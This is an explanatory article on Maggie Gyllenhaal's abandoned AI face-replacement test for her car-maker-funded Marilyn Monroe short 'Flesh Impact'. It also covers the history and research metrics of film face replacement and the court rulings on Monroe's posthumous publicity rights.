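# Maggie Gyllenhaal's abandoned AI test on her Marilyn Monroe film, and George Clooney's warning about AI fakes

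## How a car maker came to commission a film about Marilyn Monroe

The American director Maggie Gyllenhaal said on 4 September 2026 that she had tried artificial intelligence (AI) on *Flesh Impact*, her short film about Marilyn Monroe, and had discarded the result because it "fundamentally did not work". She was speaking at The Future of Creativity, an AI symposium held during the Venice Film Festival and organised by Finch & Partners and the talent agency CAA. George Clooney, the actor and director, said at the same event that he had seen AI videos of himself and Barack Obama in a conversation that never took place. Screen Daily (2026) and TechRadar's *I’ve seen AIs of me sitting with Obama talking about insane things* each reported both speakers' remarks.

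The videos Clooney described are commonly called deepfakes. These are videos, images or sound recordings, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Gyllenhaal's experiment used related technology, but with permission from the people who control Monroe's image, and on a film that a car company was paying for.

### The director and her film

Gyllenhaal was president of the festival's jury that year. She became known as an actress, in films such as *The Dark Knight*, and turned to directing with *The Lost Daughter* in 2021. Her most recent feature before the Monroe short was *The Bride!*, a fantasy based on the Frankenstein story. The festival's entry for the short, La Biennale di Venezia's *Flesh Impact*, lists it as out of competition, so it was not eligible for the prizes her jury gave. That entry gives a running time of 22 minutes, but a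 briefer listing, La Biennale di Venezia's *Flesh Impact* (2026), and the press reports give 17.

In the film, Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962 at the age of 36, has lived to be 100. She walks unannounced into a small New York theatre and asks to audition for a Broadway part that calls for a beautiful 25-year-old. Ellen Burstyn, who is 93, plays her. Peter Sarsgaard, Gyllenhaal's husband, plays the theatre director who points out that she is too old, and Sepideh Moafi plays the producer. Monroe stays, and according to The Upcoming's *Flesh Impact* (2026), a review from Venice, she performs a monologue from *Orpheus Descending* as her audition for a Tennessee Williams production. She also talks about her life, and Dakota Johnson plays the younger Monroe in flashbacks. According to Tracy (2026), in *Maggie Gyllenhaal Gives Marilyn Monroe Her Next Act*, her stories cover her childhood as an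 orphan, her failed marriages, abuse by the film studios, and how everyone recognised her but almost no one knew her.

Most of those stories are true, and many of the lines are Monroe's own, Gyllenhaal said in a film magazine interview, A Rabbit’s Foot's *Flesh Impact*. She called the film a mixture of real material and "total fantasy", the fantasy being that Monroe is back from the dead at 100. She added that this gave her some freedom, because nobody knows what Monroe would have looked or sounded like at that age, so nobody had to imitate her.

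The title comes from a phrase that Billy Wilder, who directed Monroe in *Some Like It Hot*, reportedly used for her presence on screen. She looked so solid and luminous that viewers felt they could reach out and touch her. In the film, Burstyn's Monroe adds, "And everybody did."

Johnson was a less obvious choice than Burstyn. Gyllenhaal thought of her from the start of writing but kept dismissing the idea because Johnson does not look much like Monroe. She eventually decided that physical resemblance did not matter, citing *The Lost Daughter*, in which Jessie Buckley and Olivia Colman play the same woman at two ages without looking alike. Reviewers have paid more attention to Burstyn. In Cineccentric's *Flesh Impact (short film)* (2026), the critic Lida Bach writes that Johnson does a good job but never comes close to Burstyn.

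The crew came from feature films. Lawrence Sher, the cinematographer, had shot *The Bride!*, the editor Affonso Gonçalves had cut *Hamnet*, and the production designer Karen Murphy had worked on *Elvis*. Two production companies, The Cut and Superprime, share the production credit with Innocean, an advertising agency that became involved because of how the project started.

### From a car door to a script

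Genesis is the luxury brand of the Korean car maker Hyundai. In 2026 it was preparing to launch the GV90, a large electric SUV with coach doors. The rear doors hinge at the back, so the front and rear doors open away from each other. Amy Marentic, the brand's American marketing chief, called this a "unique" way for passengers to get in and out. She described the commission in Marketing Brew's *Inside Genesis Motor America's brand film about Marilyn Monroe*, and most of what follows about its early stages comes from her account.

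The doors made the marketing team think of famous arrivals. They adapted the old question about which person, living or dead, you would most like to have dinner with, asking instead who they would most like to see get out of this car. Somebody proposed Monroe. Innocean, the agency working on the launch, then used AI to make a video of her stepping out of the car, which Marentic said "blew everybody's mind".

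Clips like this usually come from a generative video model, an AI system that learns patterns from a large body of existing footage and then produces moving images. During the learning stage, called training, the system repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits the footage. A user can then ask for a scene that no camera ever recorded, such as Monroe, who died in 1962, climbing out of an electric car from the 2020s.

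Innocean's clip was itself a deepfake by the definition given above, since it showed a real person doing something she never did. It almost certainly fooled no one in the meeting, but it still had a strong effect on them. The project later became known for a failure of AI, yet it came about partly because this AI video worked. The clip only had to help marketing people picture an idea, whereas the AI that Gyllenhaal later tried and discarded had to convey an actor's performance in a finished film.

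Genesis first needed to speak to Monroe's estate. An estate is whoever holds the rights that a dead person left behind, and it need not be a relative. Monroe's is a company, Authentic Brands Group, which manages sports, media and entertainment properties. A car maker goes to such a company for permission to use a likeness, meaning a person's recognisable face, body or voice, treated as something that an owner can license for a fee or on conditions. Genesis asked whether a Monroe project was feasible, and learned that it could coincide with the celebrations of her 100th birthday in June 2026. The estate approved, and Genesis' *First Look Images Unveiled for “Flesh Impact”* (2026), the press release of 29 July, says that the film has the estate's "blessings".

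Besides the film, Genesis worked with Authentic Brands Group that summer to develop a free exhibition at Genesis's New York showroom, according to MediaPost's *Genesis House Presents Marilyn Monroe Exhibit*. The exhibition centred on a reconstruction of Monroe's personal library.

Once the estate was on board, the company had to decide what to make. Marentic said she did not want people to think Genesis was using Monroe to sell a vehicle. Her team decided to make the film a birthday present to Monroe, giving her a serious role because she had wanted to be a serious actress. They wanted a woman to direct it and quickly chose Gyllenhaal, who had long experience of acting as well as writing and directing.

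Gyllenhaal was not sure at first that she had anything to say about Monroe. She asked for a weekend to think, and came back with the image of Monroe at 100 auditioning alone on a stage, one of the most exposed things an actor can do. Moon (2026), in *Maggie Gyllenhaal imagines Marilyn Monroe at 100*, reports her saying that Genesis had surely not imagined a Monroe who was actually 100, and that she told herself they would never go for it. Genesis accepted the idea, and she finished the script in a week. She estimates that about 95 per cent of it survived into the film. Marentic agrees that the script and the idea were Gyllenhaal's alone, although Genesis had offered suggestions.

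The published accounts conflict on two points. In the Genesis press release, Gyllenhaal says she has always been fascinated by Monroe, but she told A Rabbit's Foot that before the commission she "really wasn't particularly interested in her", and her statement for the festival says she did not know much about her. The interview is more believable, since press releases tend to smooth such things over. Marentic told Marketing Brew that Burstyn had met Monroe, but an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News says the two never met. Burstyn recalled only that Monroe once nodded to her across a nightclub. Neither discrepancy affects the order of events.

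A larger discrepancy concerns the use of AI. Marentic said that Genesis had used AI while brainstorming but considered it important to make the film with real people. Gyllenhaal said in Venice that the people who commissioned the film had asked her to use AI (quoted in full in CP24's *Director Maggie Gyllenhaal ditched AI for Marilyn Monroe film*, 2026). The accounts probably differ because Marentic was talking shortly before the premiere, when the film no longer included an AI version, while Gyllenhaal was describing an earlier stage. She did not say which of the people involved had made the request. The A.V. Club's *Maggie Gyllenhaal tinkered with AI on her new Marilyn Monroe short film* assumes that it was Genesis Motor America, the brand's American arm, because Genesis paid for the film.

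### What a brand film is

The advertising trade calls *Flesh Impact* a brand film. A company pays for a brand film in the hope that people will choose to watch it and think better of the brand afterwards. Unlike a conventional advertisement, it does not ask the viewer to buy anything. It has a story and often a well-known director and cast, and the product, if it appears, is usually part of the setting.

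Car makers have long commissioned films. BMW released its series *The Hire* only on its website, before YouTube existed. In *World premiere in Cannes*, a release promoting a later short, BMW Group says the series drew more than 100 million views. The later film, *The Calm*, features Pom Klementieff and Uma Thurman and was launched at the Cannes festival. Zach Blume, who co-founded an agency that makes such films, told Marketing Brew that the Genesis approach was very rare but had precedents. He said one difficulty is that a film that goes to festivals first cannot go straight to the public, and companies seldom like to wait.

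Genesis could wait because it did not need the film to sell the new car. Marentic said the car would also have a television commercial and the usual digital campaign. She could not imagine having made such a film at her previous employers, which include Ford, but said Genesis could because it sells luxury cars and its executive chair is a patron of the arts. The brand already sponsors museums including the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and the Tate in London.

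The car appears twice in *Flesh Impact*, according to Tracy. Monroe arrives at the theatre in a GV90 with coach doors, and later has to interrupt her audition to deal with the car's charging. The arrival resembles the scene in Innocean's AI clip, but a living actress, aged 93, plays Monroe. Tracy finds the branding subtle. The Upcoming's reviewer thinks Gyllenhaal cleverly avoids making a standard commercial, but allows that some viewers will still call it an ad. Bach's review for Cineccentric does not mention the car.

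### A finished short film

*Flesh Impact* is a commissioned short, and it was complete by the time Gyllenhaal spoke at Venice. Genesis had released stills from it more than a month before the symposium, and Screen Daily's report correctly describes it as playing at Venice. Short news items about her remarks tend to leave both facts unclear. CP24 reported that Gyllenhaal had given up on AI for "her upcoming film about Marilyn Monroe", and TechRadar also called the film upcoming. A reader who sees only a headline could easily picture a feature still in production, whose director had planned to rely on AI and then had to change course.

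The circumstances affect how much readers can conclude from Gyllenhaal's remarks. She was describing a finished attempt, on a 17-minute film for a client, and she could compare the AI version with Johnson's own performance before choosing between them. The film did not depend on the AI working. She was also speaking in the week of her premiere, to an audience with an obvious interest in hearing that human actors are better, though nothing suggests that she shaped her account to please them.

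The film was first shown to the public on Monday 7 September, three days after the symposium. The festival combined the screening with the ceremony at which Burstyn received the Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement. Burstyn spoke there about studying under Lee Strasberg, who had also taught Monroe. In October the film had its Asian premiere in South Korea at the Busan International Film Festival, which has Genesis as a main sponsor. The programmers there paired it with *Bus Stop* (1956), a Monroe film that Gyllenhaal had not seen before she began her research. She had been surprised by how good Monroe was in it. Genesis planned to release *Flesh Impact* online after the festival run.

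## How film-makers put one person's face on another, from 2016 to 2026

A film-maker who wants Dakota Johnson to look like Marilyn Monroe while keeping Johnson's acting needs face replacement, which puts one person's face on another person's filmed performance, frame by frame. In 2016 effects artists did this by building a computer model of the face, largely by hand. By 2026 a program could learn the face from existing pictures and put it on the performer almost as fast as the film runs.

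### Computer doubles built by hand

The closest precedent for reviving a dead star is *Rogue One* (2016), a *Star Wars* film set just before the original 1977 film. The story needed Grand Moff Tarkin, but Peter Cushing, who had played him, died in 1994. The effects company Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) digitally recreated Cushing as Tarkin and the young Carrie Fisher as Princess Leia. Because the plot leads straight into the 1977 film, each likeness "had to be exacting", according to ILM's page about *Rogue One*.

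The British actor Guy Henry played Tarkin on set. Cameras recorded his facial movements, and ILM transferred them to a computer model of Cushing's face. The team also combed through old footage for Cushing's mannerisms, proportions and facial reactions (*5 Highlights from the Making of Rogue One Panel*, 2017). John Knoll, who supervised the effects, called the process a "super high-tech and labor-intensive version of doing makeup" (Collinson, 2016, *ILM’s John Knoll on digitally recreating a key character for Rogue One*). According to the entertainment site Screenfice, the animators' main rule was that "realism had to trump likeness", so when an exact copy of Cushing looked less alive than a looser one, they preferred the looser one. Newer methods involve the same trade-off, which researchers can now measure.

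For *The Irishman* (2019), Martin Scorsese wanted Robert De Niro, Al Pacino and Joe Pesci to play their characters over several decades, but he would not allow markers on their faces or cameras on helmets. ILM's Pablo Helman explains in befores & afters' *De-aging De Niro* (2019) that his team mounted an infrared camera on each side of the main camera, with infrared lights that the actors could not see. Software compared the three pictures with a detailed model of the actor's present face and bent the model, frame by frame, until it matched. It then transferred the movement to a model of a younger face. Helman says the team did not change the acting afterwards, not even a blink.

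An early test, in which De Niro replayed a scene from *Goodfellas*, took eight to ten weeks to produce about eight seconds of film, and the finished picture has 1,750 effects shots. AI had a small part in the work. A program searched thousands of frames from the actors' old films for a similar angle and light, so that the artists could check their younger De Niro against the real one. Helman found that wrinkles help form an expression, so smoothing them away weakens it. Scorsese sometimes accepted an older look around the eyes to keep the expression there.

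### The deepfake method

Around 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "Deepfakes" released a method that needs no hand-built model. *DFGC 2022* (2022), a paper on a competition in making and detecting face-swap videos, credits him with it. The method uses two kinds of program. An encoder turns a picture of a face into a compact list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture.

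Suppose that actor A performs the scene and that person B's face should appear in it. The method uses one encoder, E, for both people, and a separate decoder for each, D_A and D_B. In training, each decoder learns to rebuild its own person's face:

D_A(E(a)) ≈ a

D_B(E(b)) ≈ b

Here a is any picture of A, and b any picture of B. All three programs train together until the rebuilt pictures are as close as possible to the originals. Because both people's pictures go through the same encoder, it learns to describe both faces in the same terms, as *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) explains. To make the swap, the film-maker runs a frame of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder:

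D_B(E(a))

B's decoder has only learned to draw B, so it draws B's face with the position and expression that the encoder found in A's frame. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), this design encourages the encoder to learn what the two faces have in common, such as lighting and pose, while each decoder learns what is particular to one person.

The swap can lose some of the performance. The list of numbers is much shorter than the picture, so it may not preserve a slight tremor of the lip. B's decoder was trained only on expressions in B's footage, so if A makes one that B never made on camera, the decoder has to approximate it from the nearest examples. Eyes are a particular weakness. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of the field, cites earlier work showing that the usual training penalties capture the eye region poorly. Eyes fill few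 pixels, so an error there adds little to the total penalty, though a viewer may notice it at once. The method also handles each frame separately, which can make the face flicker.

The original method also needs fresh training for every pair of faces, but it spread quickly. In *DeepFaceLab*, Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) called their free software the dominant tool for face swapping and said it could reach cinema quality. Other developers then built programs that need only one photograph of the new face. The best known is InSwapper, which researchers still use as a benchmark, although its makers have not published how they trained it.

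### Face replacement on *Here* and *Sinners*

Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024) follows a couple, played by Tom Hanks and Robin Wright, through their adult lives. It contains more than 53 minutes of complete face replacement, according to fxguide's *fxpodcast #379*. The effects company Metaphysic trained AI models on footage and photographs of the younger Hanks, then used them to generate a younger face that followed his present-day performance. It trained several models for each actor because Hanks appears at five ages and Wright at four.

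On set, one monitor showed the plain camera picture and another showed the actors looking as if they were in their twenties, with a delay of about six frames, or a quarter of a second. The director and cast used the second monitor to judge whether the actors moved like people of that age. The crew had also tested younger body doubles, but they worked much less well than the original actors. Artists still had to correct the AI's output, especially when an actor turned his head sharply, and raise it to the film's 4K resolution.

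*The art of twinning* (befores & afters, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a later film, *Sinners*, in which Michael B. Jordan plays twin brothers. For many shots, the crew filmed Jordan twice and joined the two halves of the picture. That was impractical when the brothers fight each other, so Jordan fought a stunt double, and the company Rising Sun Pictures replaced the double's head with Jordan's. After a take, Jordan repeated the movements with a light carbon-fibre ring of ten cameras resting on his shoulders. Rising Sun processed around 125,000 unique faces (presumably separate images) from more than 52 terabytes of material.

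The crew tested the method before filming and found two limits. Jordan had developed a different body language for each brother, and the double had not, so a shot with Jordan's head on the double's body did not match the rest of his performance. The crew therefore tried to film Jordan twice whenever the picture showed more than the shoulders. Jordan also complained that the ears and hairline in the test were not his. Rising Sun sometimes had to replace the whole head.

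In both productions, the face and the expressions came from the same living person, an advantage that a film about Monroe lacks. Hanks's own acting supplied the expressions for his younger face. For the fights in *Sinners*, the artists ignored the double's expressions and used those from Jordan's own session with the ten cameras. An AI Monroe's expressions would have to come from Johnson, much as Tarkin's came from Guy Henry.

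### How diffusion models replace a face

Most recent research on face replacement builds on generative video models, which usually work by diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise, like television static, to real footage, and the model learns to remove it. Once the model can do this at every level of noise, it can start from pure noise and produce new footage.

Luo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Source Video Realism*, use a recent version of the idea whose arithmetic is fairly simple. Call a value in the real footage f, a random value n, and the share of real footage t, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all footage). The mixture that the model receives is

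m = t·f + (1 − t)·n

and the model has to predict the difference v = f − n. Training penalises the square of its error. Suppose f is 0.8, n is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the right answer is 1.2. Anyone who knows that answer can recover the footage, since −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8. A real clip has a vast number of these values, and the first prediction from pure noise is rough, so the model approaches the finished picture in several steps.

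Without further inputs, the model could produce any plausible footage. To replace A's face with B's, the film-maker gives it a reference picture of B and the filmed performance of A. The picture determines who should appear, and the performance, called the driving performance, determines the pose, expression, lighting and background.

Earlier diffusion systems blanked out A's face and gave the model a summary of it, such as the positions of the eyelids and the corners of the mouth. Luo, Du and colleagues argue that this loses subtle details and can make the new face look lifeless. Their system, LivingSwap, gives the model all of A's footage. An artist first puts B's face into a few key frames, touching them up by hand if necessary, and the model fills in the frames between. It processes 81 frames at a time, a little over three seconds of film, and starts each new stretch from the last frame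 of the previous one. The researchers estimate that an artist has to edit about one fortieth as many frames as before.

A system like this ideally learns from pairs of videos that show the same performance with two different faces, but hardly any exist, so the researchers made their own. They took real footage of one person, used InSwapper to put a stranger's face on it, and trained their model to turn the fake back into the original. Because the correct answer was always real footage, the model did not have to imitate InSwapper's mistakes.

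### Adapting a general model to one face

A general video model trained on many faces may not reproduce one particular face reliably. A developer can train it further on footage of that person, but changing every number in a large model takes a lot of computing power. LivingSwap, which started from a model of 14 billion numbers, took about two weeks to train on eight high-end chips.

A common shortcut is a low-rank adapter, often called a LoRA. The developer leaves the original model as it is and trains only a small add-on. Large models keep most of their numbers in tables, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, or about 16.8 million. The adapter adds two thin matrices beside it, U with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and V with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying U by V gives a matrix of the full size, which the program adds to the original matrix W:

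new W = W + UV

Only U and V change in training. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries, which is 1/128 of the original, or less than 0.8 per cent. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more numbers.

An add-on this small can be enough because the general model already contains a good deal of information about how faces move and how light falls on them, and the adapter adds what is particular to one person. The adapter also picks up anything else the clips have in common, so if the same soft light falls on the face in every clip, the model may reproduce that light along with the face.

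In one stage of *DreamID-V*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) also avoided retraining a whole video model, though for another purpose. They froze the model's main layers and trained extra layers that feed in the performer's pose. A single setting controls how strongly the pose affects the picture.

### How well recent systems score

Researchers test these systems by measuring how much of B appears in the result and how much of A's performance remains. For identity, a face-recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the program finds no resemblance. For expression, another program fits a three-dimensional face to the original frame and to the altered one, then measures the difference between their expressions, where a lower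 figure is better.

Researchers agree less on how to measure steadiness. Guo and colleagues calculate how much the identity score varies from frame to frame. They tested several systems on 200 pairs of videos and faces, choosing difficult cases such as extreme head positions and partly hidden faces. They also asked 19 volunteers to rate the results from 1 to 5. The table gives some of their figures.

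| System | Identity (higher is better) | Variance between frames (lower is better) | Expression error (lower is better) | Volunteers' rating of video quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamID-V | 0.659 | 0.0029 | 2.430 | 4.15 |
| DreamID, one frame at a time | 0.616 | 0.0058 | 2.930 | 3.06 |
| CanonSwap | 0.397 | 0.0030 | 2.477 | 3.42 |
| REFace, one frame at a time | 0.472 | 0.0191 | 2.785 | 1.11 |

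DreamID, which processes each frame separately, comes close to the newer DreamID-V on identity, but its score varies twice as much between frames, and the volunteers liked its videos less. The researchers point out that CanonSwap does well on expression partly because it changes the face so little. They also noticed that identity scores tended to fall when the performer turned to the side or moved quickly, so they gave the difficult frames extra weight in training.

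*CanonSwap* (2025) measured steadiness differently, by comparing the movement of the image in the original and altered videos, which exposes jitter that the performer did not cause. CanonSwap scored 0.513, where lower is better, against 0.773 for SimSwap, an older program, and 1.312 for Face Adapter, which uses diffusion. It scored 0.575 for identity, against only 0.144 for FSGAN, another older program. FSGAN had a slightly lower expression error, 0.753 against 0.759, largely because it failed to change the person.

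CanonSwap scored 0.575 for identity in its developers' test and 0.397 in a competitor's. The tests use different clips and sometimes different measuring programs, so scores from separate papers are not comparable. DreamID-V had the lowest expression error in the test run by Guo and colleagues, but the highest of seven systems in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), where it scored 0.734 for identity and 3.009 for expression error. The researchers' own system, StreamingSwap, scored 0.577 and 2.484. It runs at about 20 frames a second on one high-end consumer graphics card and stayed stable in videos of up to ten minutes.

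The same paper explains why there is a trade-off between likeness and performance. The researchers took 64 real videos and replaced the faces with others that resembled the originals to different degrees. The identity scores differed by more than 0.75, but the error used in training changed by less than 0.05. Visually minor changes, such as a mild blur, produced an error of about 0.15. A model can therefore do well in training while leaving much of A's face in place. The researchers corrected this by adding a separate penalty for getting the identity wrong. The penalty raised the identity score from 0.241 to 0.573, but it also made the expressions less accurate, raising the expression error from 2.014 to 2.526.

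The most relevant test for cinema, by Luo, Du and colleagues, uses film-like clips with long takes, heavy make-up and complicated lighting. They paired each clip with two new faces, an easy one that was more similar to the original face and a hard one that was less similar. LivingSwap scored 0.532 for identity on the easy pairs and 0.367 on the hard ones, and its expression error rose from 1.943 to 2.471. InSwapper got closer to the new face on both (0.567 and 0.422) but had larger expression errors. Johnson does not look much like Monroe, so the two would probably make a hard pair.

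These figures come from research software, without the days of hand correction possible on a film. LivingSwap works on pictures 640 pixels wide or high, well below the 4K resolution of *Here*. In February 2026, *VFace*, a paper presenting another diffusion system, still listed flicker, drifting identity and inconsistent expressions as obstacles in video. An expression score compares the shapes of two faces but does not measure whether a viewer would find the performance moving, which was what mattered to Gyllenhaal.

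### Why a 1950s star is a hard target

The main difficulty with Monroe's roughly 30 films is finding enough different, usable views of her face, rather than enough frames. The 125,000 face images used for *Sinners* would fill about 87 minutes at 24 frames a second, less than the length of many features. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, and in many the star is far from the camera or facing away. A production can also use only the films it has licensed. Jordan could repeat a movement in front of ten cameras, and De Niro gave ILM hundreds of facial poses, but nobody can film Monroe again to capture a missing angle.

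The grain and lighting of old films cause further problems. Film grain is a fine random texture that changes with every frame. If a model learns it as part of Monroe's skin, her face will look grainy on a cleanly filmed body, but removing the grain first can also remove pores and fine lines. Hollywood cameramen also lit stars to flatter them, and make-up artists altered the apparent shape of their faces. The footage therefore contains few examples of how Monroe looked under a bare bulb or on a dim stage, and a model trained on it may make her look too glamorous for a plainer scene.

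Monroe's expressions may be the hardest part to recreate. Most of the surviving high-quality footage shows her playing a role, often a comic one, or posing for the press. Helman had a similar problem on *The Irishman*, where Scorsese wanted De Niro to look like a young Frank Sheeran, the film's main character, and not like his gangster from *Goodfellas*. ILM could design a new young face for Sheeran, but a model trained on Monroe's films has mainly her performances to draw on. Gyllenhaal wanted to look beyond those performances and imagine what she described to A Rabbit's Foot as Monroe's "very private inner life".

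A general model reduces the footage needed, and some programs can work from a single photograph. One photograph shows very little about how a face moves, so the program has to fill in the movement from the performer or from what it has learned about other people. Helman calls the way a particular person's face moves "behavior likeness", and he thinks people recognise one another partly by it. A replacement could therefore match Monroe's features in every frame and still not seem like her.

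### Models trained on licensed footage

Gyllenhaal said that the AI on her film was "licensable" and that the team trained it on Monroe films they had licensed, according to CP24. Thirty films are far too few to train a whole video model, so the team almost certainly adapted an existing one. If so, "licensable" could apply to the Monroe films or to the much larger body of footage used to train the existing model.

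A few companies say they have permission for the larger body of data too. Moonvalley, an AI company, announced its video model Marey in March 2025 with Asteria, a film and animation studio. In a release on Business Wire, Moonvalley said it relied only on data it owned or had licensed. The company told VentureBeat that it had spent several months making agreements directly with people who create footage, instead of copying material from the internet. Venice Production Bridge's *Hollywood’s Current Debate*, which announced a panel that Moonvalley hosted for film professionals in Venice, called Marey the first high-fidelity video generator to learn only from licensed data. Adobe also markets the video part of its Firefly model as fully licensed, according to ETCentric's *Moonvalley and Asteria Unveil Cinematic GenVid Model Marey*.

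When Marey went on general release in July 2025, it could produce clips of up to five seconds at 1080p, about a quarter of the pixels of a 4K picture, and copy a pose from one video to another. PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an ‘Ethical’ AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* (2025) reports these details and cautions that, with licensed data in general, some creators may have agreed to a platform's terms long before this kind of AI existed. A licence can therefore be valid even though the person who gave it never imagined this use. Film-makers cannot tell from a finished clip what the model was trained on, so they have to rely largely on the company's account and its contracts.

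The need for permission also limits how much footage a developer can use. In 2024 the film studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway build a model from its library. A year later the project had fallen short of its ambitions, and a person familiar with it told TheWrap that the library was too small, adding, "In fact, the Disney catalog is too small to create a model" (*What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?*). PetaPixel's *Movie Studio Lionsgate is Struggling to Make AI-Generated Films With Runway* repeated the report in September 2025. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Marey's existence suggests that a company can gather enough licensed footage if it buys from many owners. Lionsgate said it was still pursuing AI projects with other partners, and Runway did not comment, according to The Decoder's *Even Disney reportedly lacks enough data*.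 The Decoder also mentions a second obstacle, actors' rights in their own image, which a studio does not necessarily acquire by owning the film.

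## Who can license Marilyn Monroe's face

The AI test on *Flesh Impact* raised questions about permission to copy the old films for training and to use Monroe's likeness in the result. Gyllenhaal said that her team had licensed the films and that Monroe's estate, Authentic Brands Group, had approved the project. But under two American court rulings, the estate probably has no general right to control the use of her face.

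### Copyright and the right of publicity

Copyright covers a particular work, such as a film or a photograph. Training a model on a film involves copying it, so a developer without a licence risks a lawsuit from the film's owner. A developer with a licence does not need to rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. American judges have disagreed about how far that exception covers training AI models.

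Studios, rather than stars' heirs, usually own films. Monroe's estate received money from *Some Like It Hot* and *The Misfits* only because her contracts gave her a share of the profits.

The right of publicity is the legal right to control commercial use of a person's name and likeness, including their face, which nobody can hold copyright in. In the United States, it is mainly governed by state law. Some states let the right pass to a person's heirs, and in others it ends at death.

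Copyright and publicity rights can conflict over the same photograph. Milton Greene, Tom Kelley and Sam Shaw took some of the best-known pictures of Monroe, and they or their successors claimed the copyrights. If the estate owned her right of publicity, they would have needed its consent to put their own pictures on T-shirts or calendars. The estate went to court to claim that right and lost in New York and California.

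### Monroe's legal home

Much of the case depended on Monroe's domicile, the place the law treats as a person's permanent home. Someone can own houses in several states but has only one domicile, and that state's law generally determines what passes under a will. The fullest account of Monroe's domicile is Judge Wardlaw's 2012 federal appeals court opinion in *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC*.

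Monroe signed her will in New York in January 1961 and travelled to California that spring. When she died in August 1962, she owned a house in Los Angeles and still kept her New York apartment and its staff. The will did not mention her image. After several gifts, it left $40,000 of the remainder to her secretary, a quarter of the balance to her psychiatrist, Marianne Kris, and the rest to her acting coach, Lee Strasberg.

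At that time the estate's main concern was tax. California would have taxed most of Monroe's property if she had been domiciled there, so her executor, Aaron Frosch, set out to prove that she was a New Yorker. The estate's California lawyer advised him to "build as strong a case as possible". Frosch supplied sworn statements from four people close to Monroe, including her New York housekeeper, who said Monroe had told her to clean the apartment every day while she was away. In 1967 the California appraiser accepted that Monroe had died a resident of New York, and the estate paid just $777.63 in California inheritance tax.

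The estate kept to this position for decades, though doing so did not always save it money. In 1975 a California tax board agreed that Monroe had been a New York resident but still charged the estate $51,243 in unpaid income tax, plus penalties. In 1992 Nancy Miracle, who said she was Monroe's daughter, sued for half the estate. Strasberg had died ten years earlier, and his widow, Anna, had become the executor. She got the case dismissed by arguing that it fell under New York law, which gave a child in Miracle's position no claim.

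Meanwhile, other states had begun to give dead celebrities publicity rights. California did so in 1984 and Indiana in 1994. Indiana's right lasts 100 years after death and applies to anything done in the state, wherever the celebrity lived. In 2001 the estate's remaining assets passed to a new company, Marilyn Monroe LLC, which Anna Strasberg managed. In 2005 the company and its licensing agent, CMG Worldwide, sued several photographers' businesses in Indiana.

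### The New York ruling of 2007

The case against Sam Shaw's family moved from Indiana to a federal court in New York. It concerned a T-shirt with Monroe's picture, sold at a Target store in Indianapolis, and a website offering licences for her image. In *Shaw Family Archives Ltd. v. CMG Worldwide, Inc*, Judge McMahon (2007) ruled for the family without deciding where Monroe had been domiciled.

She started from the rule that people can leave in a will only what they own when they die. In 1962 none of the three states recognised a right of publicity that could pass to heirs, so Monroe had none to leave. New York and California applied the same rule about wills, so the result was the same whichever of the two Monroe had lived in.

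Marilyn Monroe LLC pointed out that the will covered all property to which Monroe "shall be in any way entitled". McMahon answered that this was standard wording, and that Monroe could not have meant to give away a right that no state would create for another 22 years. Even if the later laws had created such a right for Monroe, McMahon added, they would have given it to the relatives who inherit when there is no will. Marilyn Monroe LLC traced its claim through Strasberg, who was not one of those relatives.

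### The California ruling of 2012

Less than two weeks after McMahon's decision, a federal judge in California reached the same conclusion in the case about Milton Greene's photographs. By September 2007, the state's legislature had passed an amendment, introduced by state senator Sheila Kuehl, with the stated aim of overturning both rulings. The amended law treats the right as having existed when the celebrity died, even if that was before 1985, and allows it to pass through the clause of a will that gives away whatever is left.

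This removed the obstacle for celebrities whose estates fell under California law. New York's legislature had rejected a similar change, so the outcome for Monroe now depended on where she was domiciled when she died. Marilyn Monroe LLC began to argue that this was California.

The district judge refused to let it, and the appeals court agreed. They relied on judicial estoppel, a rule that generally prevents a party from winning one case with an argument and then winning another with its opposite. Wardlaw called it "a textbook case for applying judicial estoppel". She found that the company's new position plainly contradicted its old one, which courts and tax officials had accepted, and that the change would give it an unfair advantage, since the estate had already benefited from New York law and now wanted the benefits of California's.

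The court held the company to what the estate had said for forty years about Monroe's home state, without a trial on where she really meant to live, and applied New York law. Because New York recognised no right of publicity after death, the company had inherited none and could not enforce one against Greene's archive "or others similarly situated". The claim under Indiana's law also failed, because Indiana's own rules applied the law of the dead person's home state to questions about a will.

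Wardlaw noted that Monroe earned $27 million in 2011, the third most of any dead celebrity, according to *Forbes*. Her estate had avoided a California tax bill in the 1960s by arguing that she was a New Yorker, and it lost a far more valuable claim as a result.

### What the estate can still sell

*Marilyn Monroe's Image is Cast Into the Public Domain*, by the law professor Ochoa (2012), has the subtitle "Sort Of". This qualification matters because Authentic Brands Group, which took over the estate's business in 2011, still has several things to offer a company like Genesis.

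It can license trademarks. A trademark identifies the source of goods or services, and its owner can stop others from using a name or signature in a way that confuses buyers about that source. A trademark does not give its owner control over every picture of a person. In 1990 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the baseball player Babe Ruth's daughters, who had registered his name as a trademark and objected to photographs of him in a calendar. The court found that buyers would not take the photographs as a sign of who had made or sponsored the calendar.

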